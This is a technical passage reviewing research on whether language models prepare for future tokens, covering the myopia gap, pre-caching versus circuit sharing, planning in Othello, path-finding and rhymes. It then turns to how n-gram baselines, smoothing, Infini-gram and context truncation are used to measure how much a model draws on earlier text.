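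The myopia gap could be similarly uneven. If all of it came from 5% of tokens, the full model's advantage on those tokens would average 2.4 nats, which is larger than the whole bigram gap. Those tokens could plausibly be answers to calculations, or names that depend on several earlier clues. Wu and colleagues break the gap down by position but not by type of token, so their experiment doesn't rule this out.

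### Equal training steps

The full and myopic models had the same number of training steps, which may have put the myopic model at a disadvantage. Its gradient omits all the off-diagonal terms, so it gets less training signal from each passage. With a longer run, it might have closed part of the gap. One of the paper's authors replied that this would only make the true gap smaller than 0.12. The author also noted that the myopic model's loss in the sine task stayed flat throughout the run, so more training would probably not have helped there.

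The reply works if more training would help only the myopic model. But the full model probably had room to improve too, since it has 124 million parameters and was trained on at most 294 million tokens, or about 2.4 per parameter. Pre-caching may also take time to develop. Rofin and colleagues found that it began to influence one feature of a small language model only after a transition partway through training. If GPT-2 behaves similarly, training both models for longer could widen the gap.

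The same handicap weakens the conclusion about scale. Wu and colleagues infer from the Pythia runs that pre-caching becomes more important in larger models. If larger models take longer to adjust to myopic training, the gap would grow with size even if pre-caching mattered equally at every size. An unfair comparison would therefore exaggerate the effect they report here, whereas in the GPT-2 experiment it would work against their conclusion. Tracking the gap over a longer run at each size would help, because a gap caused only by slow adjustment should shrink as training continues.

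## Later tests of whether models prepare for future tokens

In 2026, Rofin and colleagues compared full and myopic training on children's stories and found a myopia gap of 0.76 nats, more than six times the 0.12 that Wu and colleagues had measured with GPT-2 small. They also developed a method to trace a single feature to the part of the training signal that produced it. Besides pre-caching, they identified another way that features with no use for predicting the next token can arise.

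### Three routes for the gradient

Wu and colleagues divide the gradient by pairs of positions, one where a computation takes place and one whose loss it affects. Rofin and colleagues instead pick one hidden state, at position i after layer k, and divide the gradient by whether it passes through that state. They compute the gradient once as usual and once with the chosen hidden state detached. If ∇L_j is the usual gradient of the loss at position j, and ∇L_j* is the gradient with the state detached, the three parts are

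direct = ∇L_i − ∇L_i*

pre-cached = Σ_(j>i) (∇L_j − ∇L_j*)

shared = Σ_j ∇L_j*

The starred terms cancel when the parts are added, leaving the whole gradient. The direct part comes from the prediction at i and the pre-cached part comes from later predictions, and both pass through the chosen hidden state. The shared part bypasses that state.

The shared part can still change that hidden state, because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", predicting "are" at "cabinet" depends on the subject being plural, so the loss there trains weights that attend to the subject and record its number. The same weights also run at the "the" before "cabinet", where the number of "keys" does little to help predict the next word. The hidden state at "the" may record the plural anyway, even if no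 later prediction used it from that position.

They switch off circuit sharing by training one set of parameters for the first m positions and another for the rest. The second set can still attend to the keys and values from the first. They test this with two-layer transformers on two artificial tasks with three possible tokens. In Majority, ten random tokens are followed by ten drawn from whichever tokens have been most frequent. In Conditioned Majority, the last ten are drawn from the tokens that most often followed "A" in the random part. Finding these tokens takes two steps of attention. Each position first records which token came before it, and a later position then collects the tokens that followed "A".

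The table gives the accuracy on the first token after the random part, averaged over ten seeds.

| Task | Full, one set of parameters | Full, two sets | Myopic, one set | Myopic, two sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Conditioned Majority | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Myopic models failed at Conditioned Majority with or without circuit sharing. Sharing can only spread a feature that is useful at some position, and in this task no position's own prediction requires information about whether the previous token was "A". Only the pre-cached part of the gradient trains the model to record this information.

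### Othello

The tracing method needs two training runs. After the first, Rofin and colleagues fit a linear probe for the feature, which gives them a direction in the hidden state. They then repeat the run with the same seed and data order. At each update, they calculate how far each part of the gradient moves the hidden state, along the probe's direction, towards its value in the finished model. They add up these movements over the run to get each part's influence on the feature.

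They applied this to a six-layer transformer trained on random games of Othello, a board game in which players capture pieces by trapping them. The model receives only the list of moves and has to predict a legal next one, so it needs to know much of the board, but not all of it. A piece doesn't matter for the next prediction if changing its colour would leave the same moves legal. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the influence of each part.

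| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The model also represents the irrelevant squares, though less accurately than the relevant ones. The midpoint of the shared interval is 6.4 and that of the pre-cached interval is 1.8, so most of the information about these squares is probably a by-product of circuits that the model uses for other positions. Finding the squares with a probe therefore does not by itself show that the model is preparing for later moves. The evidence that sharing contributes more than pre-caching is thin, since the two intervals overlap slightly and come from a single trained model.

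### The TinyStories gap

Rofin and colleagues trained their language models on TinyStories v2, a collection of children's stories that GPT-4 wrote in simple English. Each transformer had four layers, hidden states of 128 numbers, and about 0.8 million parameters excluding embeddings, compared with 85 million in GPT-2 small. They trained ten full and ten myopic models on 256,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each. Training ran for 1,000 updates on batches of 1,024 excerpts, equivalent to four passes through the set.

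The full models reached a loss of 2.53 ± 0.10, and the myopic models reached 3.29 ± 0.02. This means that the full models gave the actual next token about 2.1 times as much probability as the myopic ones did, as a geometric mean. The factor was 1.13 in the GPT-2 experiment.

Rofin and colleagues conclude that coherent text requires pre-caching. They report no bigram loss, so the share of the gain from context that comes from pre-caching is unknown, but it must be larger than the 6% for GPT-2. A gap of 0.76 would be 6% of the gain only if the bigram baseline had a loss of about 15.2 nats, the loss from guessing uniformly among four million tokens. With a more realistic bigram loss of 4.5 nats, the share would be 39%.

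Model size can't explain the difference from GPT-2, because the gap grew with size in the Pythia runs and these models are smaller than any in those runs. The difference may come from where myopic training stops the gradient. Rofin and colleagues describe stopping it after the model computes the keys and values, whereas Wu and colleagues put the stop before that step.

With the later stop, the loss at "cabinet" can't train the value matrix to pass on the fact that "keys" is plural. The model can still learn which earlier tokens to attend to, through its queries, and how to use the information it gets from them, through the matrix applied to the attention output. But it would use earlier text less well than a myopic model should, and part of the 0.76 would measure that handicap instead of pre-caching.

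It is unclear whether this happened. Rofin and colleagues present their procedure as the one Wu and colleagues proposed, so they may have only described the same computation loosely. Training the TinyStories models both ways would settle the question, and models this small take little compute to train.

Other differences could also widen the gap. A four-layer model has less room than a twelve-layer one to work everything out at the last moment, much as in the two-layer sine task. The stories also differ from web passages in ways that may make preparation more useful, for instance by repeating a few characters' names. The myopic loss was much higher from very early in training, but the run was short, at 1,000 updates, and a longer one might have let the myopic model catch up. These explanations have not been separated from one another, so 0.76 is weaker evidence about language in general than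 its size suggests.

The extra loss doesn't seem to come from grammar. Rofin and colleagues probed full and myopic models for the ten most common parts of speech and the ten most common grammatical relations, and found no significant difference. In every layer of the full models, the direct part of the gradient influenced these features more than the pre-cached part did.

The exception among the features they tested was a token's position in the original story from which they took the excerpt. In the second and third layers, the pre-cached part influenced this feature more than the direct part did. To estimate this position, a model has to combine clues from the whole excerpt, such as whether the characters are being introduced or saying goodbye. But one such feature can hardly account for the 0.76-nat gap, most of which remains unexplained.

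### Pre-caching scores in Gemma 2

Repeating a training run is too expensive for a large model. For Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, Rofin and colleagues therefore used a measure that needs only the finished model. They took features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state down into a few active features out of many thousands. They then removed one feature at position i and recorded how much the model's predictions changed. If d_j is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of token j with and without the feature, the score of feature w is

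Q(w) = Σ_(j>i+1) d_j / d_(i+1)

Q is a feature's total effect on later tokens, within a window of ten tokens, divided by its effect on the next token. If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.2 nats and the later ones by 0.1 nats in total, Q is 0.5. Rofin and colleagues show that Q approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence for parameters close to the final ones, if the model fits its data perfectly. This result doesn't cover earlier stages of training.

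They scored 14,565 features from layer 15. A feature for the article "An" has a Q of 0.011, which is expected because "An" restricts the next word and little else. The lowest score, 0.002, is for a feature for web code that refers to scripts and stylesheets, and the highest, 13,711, is for a feature for class and method definitions in programs. Features related to code, mathematics, syntax or text structure are more common at both extremes. The standard deviation of log Q is 1.63 for these features and 1.23 for the rest, equivalent to factors of about 5.1 and 3.4 in Q.

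Rofin and colleagues suggest that formal material needs more pre-caching because parsing code involves tracking structure over many tokens. That would explain the high scores. But Q can also be high because its denominator, the feature's effect on the next-token prediction, is tiny. In code, the next token is often certain regardless of what the model knows about the wider program. If removing a feature changes that prediction by only 0.0001 nats and later ones by 0.5, Q is 5,000. A feature with the same later effect but a next-token effect of 0.5 nats has a Q of 1. A feature that arose from circuit sharing would also score high if later positions happened to use it.

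In a further test, Rofin and colleagues examined whether pre-caching causes look-ahead, the ability to predict tokens beyond the next from one hidden state, as Wu and colleagues had considered possible. They trained linear maps from Gemma's hidden state to tokens up to five places further on, and measured how closely each feature aligned with the directions the maps used. If pre-caching caused look-ahead, features with high Q should have aligned best, but the correlation between Q and alignment was negative at every distance.

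They read this as strong evidence for the breadcrumbs explanation, in which a hidden state predicts later tokens because neighbouring predictions draw on similar features. The inference is sound for look-ahead itself. It is less informative about how much a model pre-caches, because a linear map detects only features that point to particular tokens. Information that a bracket is still open can help a model many tokens later, but it doesn't reveal which word comes three places on. A model could pre-cache a lot of this kind of information without improving the maps.

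### Mutual information

Probes and linear maps have to be trained, and part of their success may be their own. *Internal Planning in Language Models* avoids this problem by measuring mutual information between two sets of hidden states in the same model. Hidden states are too large for this to work directly, so a separate network first compresses each set into one of a limited number of codes. Counting how often pairs of codes occur together then gives

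I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) ln [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here A is the code for everything the model computed while reading a prompt, except in its last layer. B is the code for the last hidden state at a later point in the answer, just before the model chooses a token. If A carries information about B ten tokens into the answer, some of what determines that choice was already present before the answer began.

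The result depended on the task. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the information fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token after the first. In a second task, the models had to write a path between two fixed points in a network of numbered nodes. The information stayed high along the path, and with short paths it was higher for the second intermediate node than for the first. One explanation is that the models worked backwards from the goal.

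The prompts in this task allowed two correct paths and included a decoy. When the model wrote one correct path, its earlier states carried 7.6 times as much information about the other correct path as about the decoy. For problems with longer paths, which the model solved only 60% of the time, the ratio was 1.45.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* uses mutual information only for comparisons within a task and warns against treating it as a direct measure of planning. The scores are divided by the largest value in each experiment, so they can't be added up or compared with a loss in nats. They also don't separate storing the prompt from computing in advance, because hidden states that merely stored the prompt would share information with later choices even if the model computed those choices only at the end. Training a myopic model on the same paths would show how much of the information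 depends on preparation.

### Planning for the present token

Path-finding also shows that planning differs from pre-caching. In a star graph, several paths of equal length lead away from one starting node, and the model has to find the one that ends at a given target. The first step is the hard one, because nothing near the start shows which path is right. To predict that token, the model has to trace the path in its hidden states. Because this look-ahead helps predict the current token, the loss on that token trains it directly, and a myopic model could in principle learn it.

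Preparing for future tokens is hard to learn, and a model may fail to learn it even when the full gradient contains a signal for it. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on graphs with two paths of five nodes each. Models trained only to predict the next token stayed at 50%, the score for guessing, with every amount of data tested. Models trained to predict the token after that as well reached 100% with 500,000 examples. The second task gives a direct training signal to features that help predict a later token.

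In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how many steps a model can learn to trace when trained only on the first node of the answer. A small transformer managed three and failed at four, the distance from start to target in the graphs of Huang and colleagues. After further training on the task, GPT-4o and the open model Qwen3-32B reached five. GPT-5.4 reached seven with a few examples in its prompt and its written reasoning switched off. Xu and colleagues counted any accuracy reliably above chance as success, which is a lenient standard. The results suggest that planning within a single prediction is real but shallow, at least in this task and in the models tested.

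### Rhymes

The best-known case of a language model planning ahead comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model. Given a line about someone who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the model's internal state at the line break already contained words that rhyme with "grab it", and the model built the second line towards "rabbit".

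At the line break, the next token is the first word of the new line, and "rabbit" is several words away. This looks like pre-caching, but examining the finished model can't confirm it, because pre-caching is defined by the training signal that produced a feature. The feature may instead have developed because the rhyme helps a little in predicting the next word, since a line about a rabbit begins differently from one about a habit. It could also result from circuit sharing, because a model has to find a rhyme just before the end of a line, and the weights that do this also run at the line break, where the word to be rhymed has just appeared.

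### Rare planning and a small average

Even if the rhyme is a case of pre-caching, it is compatible with the small myopia gap in GPT-2. The gap grew with model size in the Pythia runs, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, is probably larger than GPT-2. Preparation that helps only on rare tokens would also barely change the average loss. If preparation raises the probability of the right rhyme word from 0.1 to 0.5, the loss on that token falls by 1.61 nats. With one such word in every 20 tokens, the average gain in verse is 0.08 nats per token. If 1% of the text is verse, the average gain over the whole collection is 0.0008 nats per token, less than 1% of the gap of 0.12.

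Failing to prepare for future tokens would also worsen a model's predictions on existing poems less than one might expect, because the poet has already chosen words that lead up to the rhyme. After reading "His hunger was like a starving", the model can look back at "grab it" and predict "rabbit" without having planned it earlier. Cross-entropy measures prediction on text like this, where every earlier word is given.

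When a model writes a couplet itself, it must prepare the line for the rhyme. If it doesn't plan a rhyme at the start, it may reach a point where no rhyming word makes sense. A full model and a myopic model could therefore have nearly the same loss on a collection of existing poems but differ clearly in how often their own couplets rhyme. Counting the rhymes in poems that each model writes would test this directly. The same comparison could be made for other tasks where early words restrict what can follow, such as code or proofs.

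## Longer n-grams as baselines in language-model evaluation

A series of n-gram baselines with increasing n can show how far back the useful context is, which the bigram gap alone can't. If L_n is the cross-entropy of an n-gram model, L_1 − L_2 is the reduction in loss from the first token of context, L_2 − L_3 is the reduction from the second, and so on. The bigram gap is L_2 minus the full model's loss.

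### Shannon's curve for printed English

Claude Shannon published a curve of this kind in 1951, using letters instead of words. He used tables of letter frequencies to calculate how uncertain the next letter of English text is, given the previous zero, one or two letters. A Stanford summary gives his results in bits per letter.

| What the prediction uses | 26 letters | 26 letters and the space |
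|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.70 | 4.76 |
| Letter frequencies | 4.14 | 4.03 |
| One preceding letter | 3.56 | 3.32 |
| Two preceding letters | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Word frequencies | 2.62 | 2.14 |

With 26 letters, the first letter of context removes 0.58 bits per letter and the second removes about 0.26. For the last row, Shannon estimated from word frequencies that a word carries 11.82 bits and divided by an average length of 4.5 letters. Predicting whole words without context therefore gives fewer bits per letter than predicting each letter from the previous two, because much of the useful context is inside the word. Longer tokens narrow the bigram gap for the same reason.

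Shannon estimated the entropy of English by asking people to guess a text letter by letter and counting their guesses. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) gives his estimate as 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. A word trigram model trained on 583 million words later reached 1.75 bits per character on the Brown Corpus, a standard sample of printed English. That is at least 0.45 bits worse than the human result, although the texts and character sets differed. Readers can evidently use a good deal of information that the previous two words don't provide.

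### Sparse counts and smoothing

In Jurafsky and Martin's newspaper figures, the first word of context lowered cross-entropy by 1.73 nats per word and the second by 0.44. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (Goodman, 2001) tested n-grams up to n = 20, trained on up to 284 million words of business news. On the full training set, the 5-gram model was 0.06 bits (0.04 nats) better than the 4-gram model. The 6-gram gained another 0.02 bits and the 7-gram 0.01. With only 100,000 words of training text, cross-entropy had already levelled off at the trigram.

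The flat part of the curve reflects the counts at least as much as the language, because English doesn't change with the size of the training set. In Goodman's example, a corpus may contain "Show Stan a good time" but not "Show John a good", so a 5-gram model has no counts for the context it needs to predict "time" in "Show John a good time". Every increase in n leaves fewer examples of each context, so the model's excess loss over the best possible n-gram predictions rises while the benefit of more context falls. The 0.06 bits are the gain from the fourth word in a model based on counts, and the gain could be larger in a model that treats John and Stan alike.

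Except for adding a constant to every count, the common smoothing methods handle missing contexts by using shorter ones. Back-off uses the shorter context only when the longer sequence has a count of zero, while interpolation always mixes the two estimates. The difference matters most for sequences that occur exactly once, which become more common as n grows, because back-off relies on that single occurrence and ignores the shorter context. In Goodman's tests, Katz smoothing, a widely used form of back-off, performed best around the trigram and got worse with longer n-grams. Interpolated Kneser-Ney smoothing kept improving or stayed level up to n = 20.

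Kneser-Ney smoothing also changes what the model falls back on. "Francisco" is a fairly common word, so a model that falls back on word frequencies gives it a fairly high probability after "on", even if "on Francisco" never occurs. But "Francisco" follows almost nothing except "San". "Tuesday" follows many different words and is a much better guess after a word it hasn't followed before. Kneser-Ney smoothing therefore replaces the frequency of a word w with contexts(w), the number of different words that precede it in the training text. For a bigram model with previous word v,

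p(w | v) = max(count(v w) − D, 0) / count(v) + λ(v) × contexts(w) / Σ contexts

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The formula subtracts the discount D, between 0 and 1, from the count of every pair that occurs. λ(v) is D times the number of different words that follow v, divided by count(v), so the second term adds back exactly as much probability as the discount removes.

Chen's three-line corpus ("John read Moby Dick", "Mary read a different book", "she read a book by Cher") is small enough to work through. It contains 17 different pairs, counting those with a start or end marker. "Moby" occurs once, before "Dick", so with D = 0.75 the factor λ(Moby) is 0.75 × 1/1 = 0.75. The pair "Moby book" never occurs, but "book" follows two different words, "different" and "a". Its probability is

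p(book | Moby) = 0 + 0.75 × 2/17 = 0.088

"A" also occurs twice, but both times after "read", so its probability after "Moby" is only 0.75 × 1/17, or 0.044. Falling back on plain frequencies would have given each word a probability of 0.083.

For the whole sentence "Moby read a book", this model has a cross-entropy of 1.77 nats per token, compared with 2.08 for the model that adds one to every count. Both have the same three lines of data and the same single word of context. (In practice D comes from tuning on separate text, which a corpus this small can't provide.)

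Goodman tested 5-gram models that dropped the four words of context in different orders when they backed off, and concluded that the immediately preceding word is by far the most important. This is a good reason to begin the curve with a bigram model and to build that model carefully.

### Weak baselines

A badly smoothed n-gram model makes any model compared with it look better. Chen and Goodman, in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, compared the common methods on news text and the Brown Corpus, tuning each method's parameters on separate text. Adding a constant to every count did poorly throughout. The ranking of the better methods changed with the amount of training data and with n. Church-Gale smoothing was the best method for bigram models with large training sets but did poorly elsewhere. Bad parameter settings also made performance much worse, and the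 best settings depended on the size of the training set. A researcher therefore can't assume that a smoothing method and settings taken from another study will give a strong baseline.

The quality of the baseline can have a large effect on published results. Iyer and Ostendorf tested two additions to n-gram models: separate models for different types of sentence, and a cache that raises the probability of recently used words. They reported that these lowered perplexity by about 19% and 16.7%, respectively. Goodman later tested both additions with the same training set and found reductions of about 9% and 7.8%. Their baseline had a perplexity of 211 and his had 95, a difference of 0.80 nats per word. The vocabularies and test texts differed, so smoothing may not explain the gap, but Goodman suspects that whatever made the first baseline worse also left more room for improvement.

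On the same text, a new model with a perplexity of 80 would be 0.97 nats ahead of a baseline at 211 but only 0.17 nats ahead of one at 95.

### Mixing n-grams with neural models

Researchers have also judged neural models by mixing them with n-gram models, usually 5-grams with Kneser-Ney smoothing. If the mixture predicts better than the neural model alone, the n-gram model must give higher probabilities to some tokens that the neural model predicts badly. According to *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024), Mikolov and Zweig found in 2012 that a 5-gram model improved the perplexity of recurrent networks, the predecessors of transformers, but Khandelwal and colleagues found in 2020 that n-gram models did little to improve transformers.

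Transformers should gain little from short n-grams. As Svete and colleagues note, a transformer can represent any n-gram model, so training could in principle have taught the network whatever a 5-gram table contributes. But earlier n-gram models used small corpora and small n, and Liu and colleagues removed both limits.

### Infini-gram

Their system covers 5 trillion tokens and has no fixed n. It stores the text with a suffix array rather than a table of counts, which would be impractical at that scale, since the 5-grams of a 1.4-trillion-token corpus alone would take up 28 terabytes. A suffix array lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. In the string "aabaca", for example, the sorted suffixes are "a", "aabaca", "abaca", "aca", "baca" and "ca". The four that begin with "a" are next to each other, so the system can count the letter by finding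 the first and last of them. The same search counts a phrase of any length. A search takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, and the index needs 7 bytes per token.

To predict the next token, the ∞-gram model, as Liu and colleagues call it, works as follows:

1. Find the longest sequence at the end of the prompt that occurs anywhere in the corpus.
2. Collect the tokens that follow its occurrences.
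3. Use their relative frequencies as the probabilities.

If the longest match is 15 tokens long, the model is in effect a 16-gram model for that prediction. It uses no smoothing, so a token that never follows the match gets a probability of zero. Because a zero probability would make the cross-entropy infinite, Liu and colleagues report accuracy for the ∞-gram model and perplexity only for mixtures.

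The corpus was 360 billion tokens of the Pile, filtered to remove documents that overlapped heavily with the test text. The ∞-gram model predicted 47% of tokens correctly, and a 5-gram model predicted 29%. The ∞-gram model's median effective n was 7, and its accuracy was above 75% on tokens where the effective n was 16 or more. In more than half of all cases, the same token followed every occurrence of the matched context, and that token was correct 75% of the time.

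The comparison may somewhat disadvantage the 5-gram model, because a prediction counted as right only if the actual next token had a probability above 0.5. Long matches have few occurrences and often give one token a probability of 1, but a 5-gram model may rank the right token first with a probability of 0.3 and still fail the test.

Liu and colleagues computed each mixture as a weighted average of the two models' probabilities. They used more than one weight because the ∞-gram model is more reliable when only one continuation exists. The table gives perplexities on the Pile's test set, and the last column converts the improvement to nats per token.

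| Neural model | Alone | With ∞-gram | Gain in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 22.86 | 13.58 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2, 1.6 billion | 14.61 | 9.93 | 0.39 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 8.61 | 7.36 | 0.16 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 5.83 | 5.06 | 0.14 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | 4.65 | 4.20 | 0.10 |

Within each family, larger models gain less. The GPT-2 models gain the most, probably because their training data did not include the Pile, so the ∞-gram model supplies text that is new to them. GPT-Neo was trained on the Pile and still gains 0.16 nats. When Liu and colleagues added another 1.4 trillion tokens to the corpus, the perplexity of the mixture with the largest Llama-2 model fell further, to 3.95.

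These gains don't carry over to text generation. In preliminary tests, the mixture sometimes produced irrelevant tokens that pulled the rest of the text off topic. A bad ∞-gram prediction does less harm when the next token is given, because the neural model still contributes to that token's probability.

### How often a transformer agrees with n-gram rules

N-grams can also be used to describe a transformer's predictions, rather than as a baseline for them. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) trained a 160-million-parameter model on TinyStories and measured how often its top prediction matched that of at least one n-gram rule based on the same training stories.

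Each rule keeps each of the last seven tokens, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard that any token can match. After "the tired dog", one rule looks up what followed "the tired dog" in the training text. Another drops "tired" and looks up "the dog". A third replaces "tired" with a wildcard, so it also counts what followed "the brown dog" and "the furry dog". For each prediction, Nguyen chose the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's and checked whether the two had the same top token. He repeated this with a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia.

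| Rules allowed | Agreement on TinyStories | Agreement on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only (bigram) | 30.0% | 24.3% |
| Longest match of up to seven tokens | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Match of any length up to seven | 65.6% | 52.8% |
| The same, with tokens dropped | 71.1% | 58.3% |
| The same, with tokens dropped or wildcards | 78.0% | 65.0% |

(With another measure of closeness, the last row rises to 79% and 68%, the figures in Nguyen's abstract.)

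Only the first two rows are predictions in the ordinary sense, because their rule is fixed before the transformer's output is known. In the other rows, the rule is chosen using the transformer's prediction. On TinyStories, choosing just the length of the match in this way adds 9 points, and the full set of several hundred rules adds another 12. Enough rules would guarantee agreement, because a set with one rule for each token in the vocabulary, where each rule always predicts its token, would score 100%.

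Nguyen guards against this by also measuring the distance between the two sets of probabilities. This distance is half the sum of their absolute differences, so it is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no token in common. On TinyStories, the average distance fell from 0.74 with the bigram rule to 0.27 with the full set, so the larger set does fit better. But Nguyen calls the result a description rather than an explanation, because it gives no way to tell in advance which rule will fit.

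### Better predictions and similar predictions

Two models can have the same top prediction for a token but very different losses, or different top predictions but similar losses. Suppose the next token after "New" is "York". An n-gram model gives "York" 0.40 and "Jersey" 0.30, while a transformer whose context mentions Manhattan gives them 0.95 and 0.02. Both models' top prediction is "York", but the transformer's loss is 0.87 nats lower. If the n-gram model instead gives "York" 0.34 and "Jersey" 0.36, and the transformer gives them 0.36 and 0.34, their top predictions differ, but the transformer's loss is only 0.06 nats lower.

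Agreement with n-gram rules can also stay flat over a whole test set while a model's predictions improve. On Wikipedia, Nguyen found that increasing model size from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters lowered the loss by 0.37 nats, from 2.63 to 2.26, and raised the accuracy of the top guess from 50.0% to 54.9%. Agreement with the best-fitting n-gram rule, by the measure used in his abstract, barely changed, from 67.8% to 67.7%.

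In the GPT-2 comparison, one token of context gave 73% of the full model's improvement over a uniform guess. In Nguyen's models, the bigram rule's top guess matches the transformer's less than a third of the time. The datasets differ, but the figures are consistent, because the previous token can greatly lower the loss without determining the next one. For example, knowing that the last token is "the" rules out most of the vocabulary but still leaves many possible nouns.

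Agreement with counts isn't always desirable. Nguyen also trained a transformer bigram model by masking attention so that each token could attend only to itself. Its predictions were much closer to the bigram counts than those of the ordinary transformer given a single token, but they were still far off for rare tokens. He treats this as a failure of optimisation, which is reasonable when measuring how well a model has learned its training text. But if a token occurred only once in training, the counts give probability 1 to the one continuation seen there, and a model that spreads its probability more widely will usually have a lower loss on new text. A trained bigram baseline should therefore be judged by its loss on held-out text rather than its distance from the counts.

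### Long matches and memorised text

In a bigram model, it is clear what context contributes. The counts of tokens that follow "the" come from a huge number of passages, and the prediction reflects what those passages have in common. A 15-token match, however, may occur only once in the corpus. The ∞-gram model then copies the next token from that one passage, and the context serves mainly to locate the passage.

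A language model can use earlier tokens to apply a general pattern or to recite memorized text, and both lower its loss. A model that gives "are" a high probability after "The keys to the cabinet" and a model that recites a software licence would each show a large bigram gap, which would shrink if the earlier text were missing. But the agreement pattern also works for sentences nobody has written before, unlike the memorized licence.

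Stored text can greatly improve a model's predictions. Liu and colleagues used emails from the energy company Enron to test a model trained only on public-domain text. Mixing it with the ∞-gram model lowered perplexity from 15.71 to 4.85, a gain of 1.18 nats per token. Both models had the same preceding text, but the ∞-gram model added stored text from the Pile, which includes other emails from the same collection.

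A neural network can also get better at predicting from long contexts while getting worse at predicting from short ones. Nguyen trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on TinyStories for ten passes, by which point its loss was rising on held-out stories but still falling on the training stories. When he scored the same model with only the last two to seven tokens as context, its loss eventually rose on both sets. He attributes this to the network using its capacity to memorise long passages and getting worse at predicting from short ones. On the training stories, this would make the apparent benefit of long context grow while the model became less useful on new text.

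Held-out text is the usual safeguard, but it works only if the text is new. Liu and colleagues point out that the definition of contamination is uncertain, since a sentence that appears in both the training and test sets may be contamination or may be a quotation that a model would also meet in ordinary use. A match alone also doesn't show that a model has copied. More than 90% of the tokens in their test text followed a sequence of at least four tokens that also occurred in the corpus, and most of those sequences are ordinary phrases.

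An index such as theirs could still help interpret a bigram gap. For every token in the test text, it gives the length of the longest match in the training data and how often that match occurs. A researcher could average the log-ratio between the full model and the bigram baseline separately for tokens with short matches and tokens with long, rare ones. A gap that came mostly from the tokens with long, rare matches would suggest recall of particular documents. A gap of similar size among the tokens with short matches would be much better evidence that the model combines earlier words in ways that aren't explicit in its training text.

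## Measuring context use by removing context from a trained model

Researchers can measure how much a trained model uses context by removing or altering earlier text and seeing how much the model's loss rises. They either cut off everything before the last k tokens, or keep the earlier text but shuffle it or delete some of its words. This costs less than a bigram baseline, which needs its own training run. The same model gives results for every k, and the method works even on models that are too expensive to retrain.

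### Truncating the input

To find the loss with k tokens of context:

1. Choose a position t in the test text and keep only the last k tokens up to and including x_t.
2. Run the model on those tokens as if they were the whole text, and record −ln p for x_(t+1).
3. Do the same at many positions and average the results to get L(k).
4. Repeat with other values of k, scoring the same tokens each time, and plot L(k) against k.

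The curve falls as k grows and flattens where more context stops helping. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018), Khandelwal, He and colleagues plotted such curves for LSTMs, recurrent networks that read one token at a time and carry forward a summary of the past. They trained the networks on newspaper articles from the Penn Treebank and on Wikipedia articles, then varied k from 5 to 1,000. Perplexity came within 1% of its unlimited-context value, a difference in loss of about 0.01 nats, at 150 tokens for the newspaper articles and 250 for Wikipedia. Changing the size of the network changed its loss but not the shape of the curve.

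The curve's shape did depend on the predicted word. For words that occurred at least 800 times in training, the curve was flat after 50 tokens, while rarer words needed more than 200 tokens of context. Determiners such as "the" needed only the last 10.

Some flattening is unavoidable. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) cites a proof by Sharan and colleagues that longer context brings only marginal average gains if the mutual information in a sequence is bounded. The reason is simple for a source whose statistics don't change over time. Let h_k be the lowest loss any model can reach with k tokens of context, and h the lowest with unlimited context. The mutual information between the past and the future is

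I = Σ_(k≥0) (h_k − h)

Since h_k never rises as k grows, each of the first k + 1 terms is at least h_k − h. It follows that

h_k − h ≤ I / (k + 1)

If the past and future share 200 nats of information, 1,000 tokens of context are enough to get within 0.2 nats of the best possible loss. Distant text could still matter a lot for a few tokens, because the bound applies only to the average loss.

### Lost information and unfamiliar input

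With k = 1, the truncated model is a bigram model. Running GPT-2 once on each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary would take little compute and give a complete table of its predictions. But this table is likely to be a poor baseline because, as with zeros added only after training, the model has had little training on such input. In a window of 1,024 tokens, only one of the 1,023 predictions is based on a single token.

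A token at position 1 also looks like the beginning of a text. For example, "The" might follow a full stop with probability 0.10 in running text. Few documents begin with a full stop, and those that do may begin with something like ".NET". If the training passages all started at the beginning of a document, the model might give "The" a probability of only 0.01 after an isolated full stop. Its loss on "The" would then be 2.30 nats higher than a trained bigram model's, although both models saw only the full stop. Cutting the training text at random points would avoid this problem, but one-token contexts would still be rare.

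The rise in loss therefore has two parts:

L_truncated(k) − L_F = [L_trained(k) − L_F] + [L_truncated(k) − L_trained(k)]

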